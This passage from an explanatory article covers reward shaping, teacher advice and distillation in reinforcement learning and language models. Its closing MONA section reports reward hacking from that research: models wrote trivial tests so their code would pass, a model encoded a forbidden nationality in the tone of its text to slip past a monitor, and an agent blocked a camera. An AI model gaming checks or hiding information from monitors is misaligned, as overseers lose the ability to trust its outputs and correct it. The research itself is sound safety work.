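Kwon and colleagues do claim that guarantee for their teacher-value method. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher, their 1-billion-parameter learner scored 3.97 on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which another language model grades the answers. The learner scored 3.70 when it trained on people's preferences alone. The teacher scored 5.74. Replacing the teacher's values with its log-probabilities for individual tokens lowered the learner's score to 3.43.

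The guarantee doesn't hold for the method as they describe it. The learner trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the result depends on the difference between the two totals. Over a whole answer, the changes in value add up to the teacher's value for the finished text minus its value for the prompt. The prompt is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Only one difference remains:

$$\alpha\,[V_T(\text{preferred answer}) - V_T(\text{rejected answer})]$$

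where α is the weight on the teacher's values. The guarantee requires a potential of zero at the end of an episode. If Kwon and colleagues had set it to zero, this difference would vanish and the teacher would have no effect on training at all.

The paper's proof treats the teacher's value for the final state as harmless because it depends on that state and not on the actions. But in a language model, the final state is the complete answer, which the learner's actions determine. So the improvement from 3.70 to 3.97 comes from the part of the advice that can change the best policy. In effect, training pushes the learner more strongly towards the preferred answer when the teacher gives that answer a higher final value than the rejected one.

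Under this method, the learner has little opportunity to exploit the teacher's scores because it trains only on a fixed set of answers. If it wrote its own answers during training, it could search for text that the teacher overrates.

### Balancing the teacher and the answer check

*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows why a simple weighted sum of the teacher's token scores and a check of the final answer can fail to keep the learner on task. The teacher is a frozen copy of the learner that is also given the correct answer.

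Each objective has a *gradient*, the direction and size of the change it would make to the model's parameters. In some runs, the answer check's gradient was up to 13,000 times as large as the teacher's. If the objectives have equal weights and one gradient is 1,000 times as large as the other, the objective with the smaller gradient gets worse whenever the two directions are more than about 90.06 degrees apart, so even a very slight conflict is enough to cancel the teacher's influence.

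This is the reverse of the problem in Reid's game, where a large penalty weight could make the teacher outweigh the task. A fixed weight is hard to choose in either case. Jiang and colleagues found that the ratio between the gradients stays fairly stable during a run but varies about tenfold between tasks. On grade-school maths problems, the methods that used a simple weighted sum collapsed by training step 500.

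The repair first brings the two gradients to a similar size. One version then removes the teacher's influence at every token where the gradients conflict, and another only reduces it. Both stayed stable in the runs where the weighted sum collapsed.

About 40% of tokens showed such a conflict, but the teacher may be right at some of them. The answer check gives every token in a successful answer the same credit, so if the teacher correctly gives a useless token a low score, the gradients conflict. Ignoring the teacher wherever they conflict makes training more stable but may discard some of its most useful scores.

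### Where the comparison with grid worlds fails

A language model can't return to an earlier state the way a learner in a grid can return to a cell, because the model's state includes everything it has written. Even repeating a sentence makes the text longer and so creates a new state. The model therefore can't loop through the same states within a single answer, and it can prolong the episode only by writing more. Household and shopping tasks are closer to a grid, since the model can see the same cabinet twice, for example.

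Reid's penalty for an action is also fixed once the teacher's table is frozen. In on-policy distillation, a token's score changes with the learner's own probabilities, even if the teacher stays the same. A token can have a positive score early in training, a score of zero once the learner gives it the same probability as the teacher does, and a negative score if the learner gives it a higher one. The score therefore discourages the learner from raising a token's probability past the teacher's, which a fixed bonus doesn't do.

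Many of these methods also credit each token or step only with its own score. They resemble Knox and Stone's learners with a discount factor of 0, which had no incentive to loop to collect later rewards. Seeking a larger total reward is therefore a less convincing explanation for such a language model's endless answers than it was for the behaviour of Reid's hunter. A faulty score for stopping, or a teacher that no longer understands the text, may be enough to cause them.

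Finally, Reid's learners started with no knowledge of the task, but a language model has usually learned a great deal before the teacher starts scoring it. Wang and colleagues gave their models up to 1,024 attempts at each maths problem. Distillation helped most with up to 64 attempts, and with many more, the original model did nearly as well. This suggests that the teacher mainly made the learner more likely to give correct answers it could already write.

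## How can advice be added without inviting exploitation?

A potential must score states, but many teachers judge actions instead. A trainer who praises a step to the right hasn't said how good the next cell is, and adding the praise directly to the reward can produce loops like those in the hunting game and the dog-training experiments. Designers have several other safeguards, each of which protects something different.

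| Safeguard | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the size of the advice | The learner still reaches the goal | The learner may take a longer route |
| Fade the advice out | The learner ends up training on the task reward alone | Good advice may end too soon, and bad advice too late |
| Use the advice only to choose actions | The learner's values describe only the task | The designer has to change the learning algorithm |
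| Convert the advice into a changing potential | The best policy, if the potentials cancel correctly | The advice may stop speeding up learning |
| Stop the learner planning for later rewards | The learner gains nothing by setting up later rewards | The learner can't discover good plans that the teacher doesn't foresee |

### Keeping the advice small

Papudesi and Huber (2003), in *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, calculate how large an advice reward can be before it creates a loop. In their simplest case, the only task reward is R, for reaching the goal, and the teacher rewards a single step, from state A to state B, with an amount r. State B is closer to the goal, and carrying on from there is worth γⁿR. The learner could also step back to A, collect r on the way to B again, and then carry on. To make this detour worse than going straight to the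 goal, the designer needs

$$\gamma\,(r+\gamma^{n+1}R) < \gamma^n R$$

which rearranges to

$$r < (1-\gamma^2)\,\gamma^{\,n-1}R$$

In the sparse version of the corridor, with R at 1 and γ at 0.9, suppose the teacher rewards only the step from cell 1 to cell 2. Going straight to the goal from cell 2 is worth 0.9, so n is 1 and the limit on the advice reward is 0.19. With an advice reward of 0.3, going back to cell 1 and then to cell 2 again is worth 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.81), or about 1.0, so the learner does better by looping. With an advice reward of 0.1, the same detour is worth about 0.82, so the learner goes on to the goal.

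The limit on the advice reward shrinks with distance from the goal. If continuing from B is worth only 0.9²⁰, the limit is about 0.026. It also shrinks as γ approaches 1, and without discounting, any positive advice reward can be exploited.

When several actions carry advice, Papudesi and Huber use a stricter rule, which requires an action's total reward, including the advice, to stay below (1 − γ)Q(s, a). Since Q(s, a) is that reward plus γV(s′), the action's value must then be lower than the value of the state it leads to. Values therefore rise at every step of the learner's preferred route, so the route can't return to an earlier state. For the step from cell 1 to cell 2, the stricter rule lowers the limit from 0.19 to 0.09.

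Penalties need a limit too. If the teacher heavily penalises every action that leaves a group of states, the learner may do best by circling inside the group forever. In the sparse corridor, going right from cell 1 is worth 0.81, so a penalty of more than 0.81 makes that step's value negative, while walking between cells 0 and 1 is worth 0. Papudesi and Huber therefore keep penalties small enough that the best action's value stays above zero. Reid's game avoids this problem because every step has a reward of −1, so without discounting, circling forever would be worse than any finite penalty for leaving.

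One demonstration of the limits uses a simulated robot that finds its way between marked locations on a map. The program converts an adviser's recommended moves into rewards. If a location has four possible moves and the adviser recommends one of them once, that move earns three quarters of the largest reward allowed, and each alternative loses 0.1. If the adviser recommends all four equally often, the advice cancels out, because the adviser probably doesn't know which is best.

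Without advice, the robot took the shortest route. When the adviser recommended a move from one location to another, the robot changed its route to include that move. The adviser then recommended the reverse move as well, which could have sent the robot back and forth. The robot avoided the loop and still reached its target.

Papudesi and Huber demonstrated this method on one map, and it protects less against exploitation than a potential function does. The robot still completes the task, but the adviser can make it take a longer route. They intended this, since an adviser may have good reasons to prefer a particular corridor.

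The limits also depend on the learner's current value estimates. If these start at zero, both limits are zero until the learner first reaches the goal, so the advice has no effect when a learner with a sparse reward most needs help.

### Eight ways to use human feedback

In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) tested a wider range of options. They started with models that had learned to predict a human trainer's feedback on each action, on a scale from −1 to 1. From the models of 19 trainers in Mountain Car, they selected the best one and one of middling quality. They then gave each model to a new learner that also received the task reward of −1 per step.

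The learner used a form of SARSA with a simple function in place of a table. Each method was tested in at least 30 runs of 500 episodes. Methods with a fading weight or probability multiplied it by 0.98 after each episode, so it halved about every 34 episodes.

The table compares each method's total task reward over the 500 episodes with that of the best learner without feedback. The results are for learners that started with low value estimates, which suited most of the methods better.

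| How the learner used the feedback model | Did its influence fade? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the reward | Yes | Better |
| Extra input to the value estimate | No | Worse |
| Initial training for the value estimate | No | No consistent gain |
| Added to the value estimate, including during updates | No | Better |
| Extra action that copies the model's choice | No | Better with the best model, much worse with the other |
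| Added to the value estimate only when choosing actions | Yes | Best |
| Model sometimes chooses the action | Yes | Second best |
| Potential for each state | No | Little effect |

Most of the successful methods also did better in the last 100 episodes than learners without feedback did after 1,000 episodes. So the feedback seems to have improved the final policy as well as speeding up learning.

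Knox and Stone think the best methods worked because they gently influenced the learner towards the trainer's choices and then gradually reduced this influence. The evidence that reducing it helped is only correlational, because they didn't test the same method with and without the reduction. They also kept settings they had tuned for a learner without feedback, which may explain why the methods that changed the learner's inputs, actions or initial estimates did badly.

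The reward method may also have been fairly safe in this task. With a weight of 1 or less, even the strongest praise could only cancel the −1 reward for each step, so no loop could earn a positive total. A larger weight, or a task without a negative reward for each step, would remove that protection.

### Why the potential did so little

Knox and Stone set each state's potential to the highest feedback the model predicted for any action there. This discards most of the information in a trainer's feedback. If a trainer in the corridor gives 1 for every step to the right, the highest feedback is 1 in every cell. The potential is then constant, so without discounting it adds nothing to the reward until the learner reaches the goal.

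They conclude that the trainers' feedback mostly compared actions within a state and gave little information about which states were better. The result is therefore weak evidence about potentials from a teacher with a value function, which does compare states.

### Low starting values

Without feedback, the learner did best when its value estimates started at zero. With feedback, nearly every method did better when the estimates started at about −120, which is roughly the return of a good policy.

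Starting values that are too high make the actions a learner tries look worse than the untried ones, as Müller and Kudenko later found with potentials. Human feedback prolongs the problem by discouraging the learner from trying the untried actions and finding out that they are worse.

A designer who tests a teacher with only one set of starting values could wrongly conclude that the advice doesn't work.

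### Why it helps to keep advice out of the reward

Suppose a fading weight w multiplies the advice of the earlier teacher, which wrongly adds 2 to the reward for staying in cell 2 of the original corridor. Staying there earns a positive reward while w is above 0.5, and without discounting, the learner's entry for staying can keep growing. When the weight falls, the inflated entry remains, and the learner has to unlearn it.

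If the learner uses the advice only to choose actions, its table converges to the true values of −2 for staying and −1 for going right. It still chooses to stay while w is above 0.5, because −2 + 2w is higher than −1. But once w falls below 0.5, after 35 episodes with Knox and Stone's schedule, it goes right immediately because its table doesn't need correcting.

Lowering the weight after each episode fails if the learner follows this advice perfectly, because it then never finishes the first episode. The learner needs some random moves or a time limit to end the episode.

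Fading also requires a guess about how good the teacher's advice is. Satsangi and Behboudian point out that a fixed schedule wastes training when the advice is bad and may end too early when the advice is good. Value gating avoids a fixed schedule, but it requires an estimate of the teacher's actual return.

### Turning any advice into a potential

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) presents a method meant to let a designer use any advice reward without changing the best policy. The learner trains a second table, Φ, on the advice with its sign reversed, and receives the changes in Φ as added reward. Brys and colleagues used the same method to transfer a teacher's policy.

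Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner. The advice rewarded every step right or down, much like the reward that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles. When they added the advice directly to the reward, the learner found a loop and became worse at reaching the goal over 100 episodes. When they used the learned potential instead, the learner reached the goal sooner than one without advice.

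They also tested the learned potential on balancing a pole for up to 10,000 steps. By the end of training, the learner using it averaged 9,982 steps, compared with 9,511 when they added the advice directly and 5,115 without advice. They had tuned the discount factor separately for each method. With the same discount factor for all three, the averages were 8,662, 6,357 and 5,115. Loops do no harm in this task because the aim is to keep the episode going.

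### The flaw in the proof

Harutyunyan and colleagues reasoned that the potentials cancel over time and leave only the starting value of Φ. If Φ starts at zero, nothing would be left to affect the learner's choices.

Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is true only for the first action in training. For an action taken later, the sum of future advice terms starts at that action, so what remains is the current value of Φ. By then, Φ is no longer zero, and it differs between actions:

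$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi_t(s,a)$$

Once Φ has converged, −Φ is the expected total advice reward after taking the action. The shaped value is therefore the task return plus the advice return, as if the designer had added the advice directly. Harutyunyan and colleagues' good result in the grid probably depended on the period before Φ converged.

Their tests didn't include harmful advice. In Behboudian and colleagues' four-cell grid, where the advice led away from the goal, the learner still failed even with more random exploration.

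Adding the current Φ back when choosing actions restores the best policy, but it can work against good advice. Suppose a good move received its advice reward when its Φ was −1, and Φ has since fallen to −3. The reward raised the move's value by 1, and the correction now lowers it by 3. In the four-cell grid, a learner with good advice and this correction learned more slowly than one without advice.

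### Two tables and a fading weight

Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The learner keeps one table for the task reward and another for the advice, and picks the action with the highest

$$Q(s,a)-\xi\,\Phi(s,a)$$

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches zero. After that, the learner chooses actions using only the table for the task.

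The learner found the shortest route in the four-cell grid even when the advice was harmful. Good advice sped up learning slightly in that grid, with clearer gains in the larger grid and in pole balancing.

In the four-cell grid, the best results came from fading bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. The experimenters knew which advice was good, but a designer usually doesn't, and so doesn't know which schedule to use.

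The second table also makes this method more vulnerable early on than Knox and Stone's. The table adds up future advice, so while ξ is 1 the learner ranks actions by task return plus advice return and can still be drawn into a loop. Knox and Stone's learner considers only the predicted feedback on the next action. In both methods, the loop doesn't distort the values in the task table, and the learner is no longer drawn to it once the weight on advice reaches zero.

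### Advice that changes during training

A potential can change during training without changing the best policy, as Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012. The advice term has to use the old potential for the state the learner leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Bahrpeyma applies this to fading weights. If w₁ is the weight when the learner leaves a state and w₂ the weight when it arrives in the next, the correct advice term is

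$$F=\gamma w_2\Phi(s')-w_1\Phi(s)$$

Suppose there is no discounting, and the learner steps from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 and back. Between the two steps, the weight falls from 1 to 0.98. If the designer multiplies each change in potential by the current weight, the learner earns +10 and then −9.8, a net gain of 0.2. With the correct formula, it earns +9.8 and then −9.8, so the net gain is zero. Multiplying by the current weight is safe if the weight changes only between episodes.

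Many neural-network learners store past steps and train on them again later, when the potential may have changed. If the program recalculates only the second half of a stored advice term, the potentials no longer cancel. Recalculating both halves makes the potentials cancel, but the reward then keeps changing while the learner trains on it. Müller and Kudenko recalculate stored rewards this way in their robot experiments, and Bahrpeyma therefore lists their guarantee as unverified.

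Bahrpeyma gives the 2015 method the lowest of five grades for theoretical guarantees because its original proof failed. Behboudian and colleagues' replacement gets the second-highest grade because it recovers the best policy once the advice has faded. For live human trainers, Bahrpeyma recommends using the feedback as advice that acts on the policy and then fades, rather than treating it as a reward.

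*Generalized Reward Matching*, a 2024 preprint by Forbes and colleagues, allows any bonus as long as the program subtracts the bonus's full discounted value before the episode ends. As with a potential, the learner then can't keep what it gains from repeating a loop. Look-back advice is the special case where the program subtracts the bonus one step later.

Another option is to adjust the weight according to how well the learner does on the task. A 2020 method by Hu and colleagues learned to ignore harmful advice in this way, but it adds a second optimisation problem and doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Bahrpeyma compares methods of changing advice, and none of them both adjusts the advice by measured performance and provides that guarantee, though Bahrpeyma doesn't suggest that the combination is impossible.

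### Learners that don't plan for later rewards

All these methods assume that the task reward is right. If the learner can also manipulate the task reward, fading out the advice leaves it with a reward it can exploit.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this by limiting how far ahead the learner is trained to look. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, who plays the role of the teacher here, predicts how useful an action will be for the rest of the task. The learner receives this approval together with the immediate reward, and training reinforces the action using only that total. Later rewards don't count:

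$$\text{training signal}=r(s,a)+\text{approval}(s,a)$$

Knox and Stone's learners with a discount factor of 0 worked much the same way. Cheng and colleagues also shorten the horizon but lengthen it again during training. Farquhar and colleagues keep it short because they don't trust the reward that a far-sighted learner would pursue.

A short-sighted learner gains nothing by making a later judge easier to fool, but it still benefits from misleading the overseer about its current action.

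### Easy tests, hidden nationalities and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. The code's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed.

Suppose a thorough set of tests and an easy set both score 0.9, and the code then earns 0.5 with the thorough tests and 1 with the easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares totals of 1.4 and 1.9, so it favours the easy tests. MONA compares only the two scores of 0.9 when it trains the test-writing step, which removes the reason to write easy tests but doesn't encourage thorough ones.

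This matches the results from ten training runs per method. The ordinarily trained model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and it scored well on those but badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less of the training reward but wrote better code. The starting point was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

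In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor didn't notice. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score hardly changed, and that model reached about the best accuracy possible without using nationality.

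The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. The experiment is therefore better evidence for short-sighted training than for the value of the overseer's approval.

The third experiment tested approval more directly, in a grid world where an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one of two boxes and then push both into the hole. Each box added 1 to the reward and each step subtracted 0.01, so without discounting, blocking the camera increased the total reward if it took fewer than 100 extra steps.

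The researchers used the values of a well-behaved policy as the approval. An agent that looked only one step ahead pushed in a single box, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, there were some horizons at which the agent completed the task without learning to block the camera.

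### What approval can't fix

MONA doesn't prevent cheating that is rewarded within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer, and training would reinforce this immediately. Farquhar and colleagues expect such tricks to be easier to detect than plans spread over several steps. Easier detection depends on the designer choosing steps small enough to judge, and a language model can do a lot in one long answer.

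The approval also has to be a prediction. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, and the result was used as approval for the rewritten application. The learner again hid the nationality in the application's tone, because the frozen model responded to that tone. An overseer who bases approval on what happened next rewards whatever produced that result, including tricks the overseer hasn't noticed.

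MONA's main drawback is that the learner can't discover good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game of the 2016 Go match between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Because the rules of Go define winning exactly, a far-sighted learner can safely surprise its teachers. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for much more capable systems with less reliable rewards, and in January 2025 they advised developers of current systems to improve their monitoring first.
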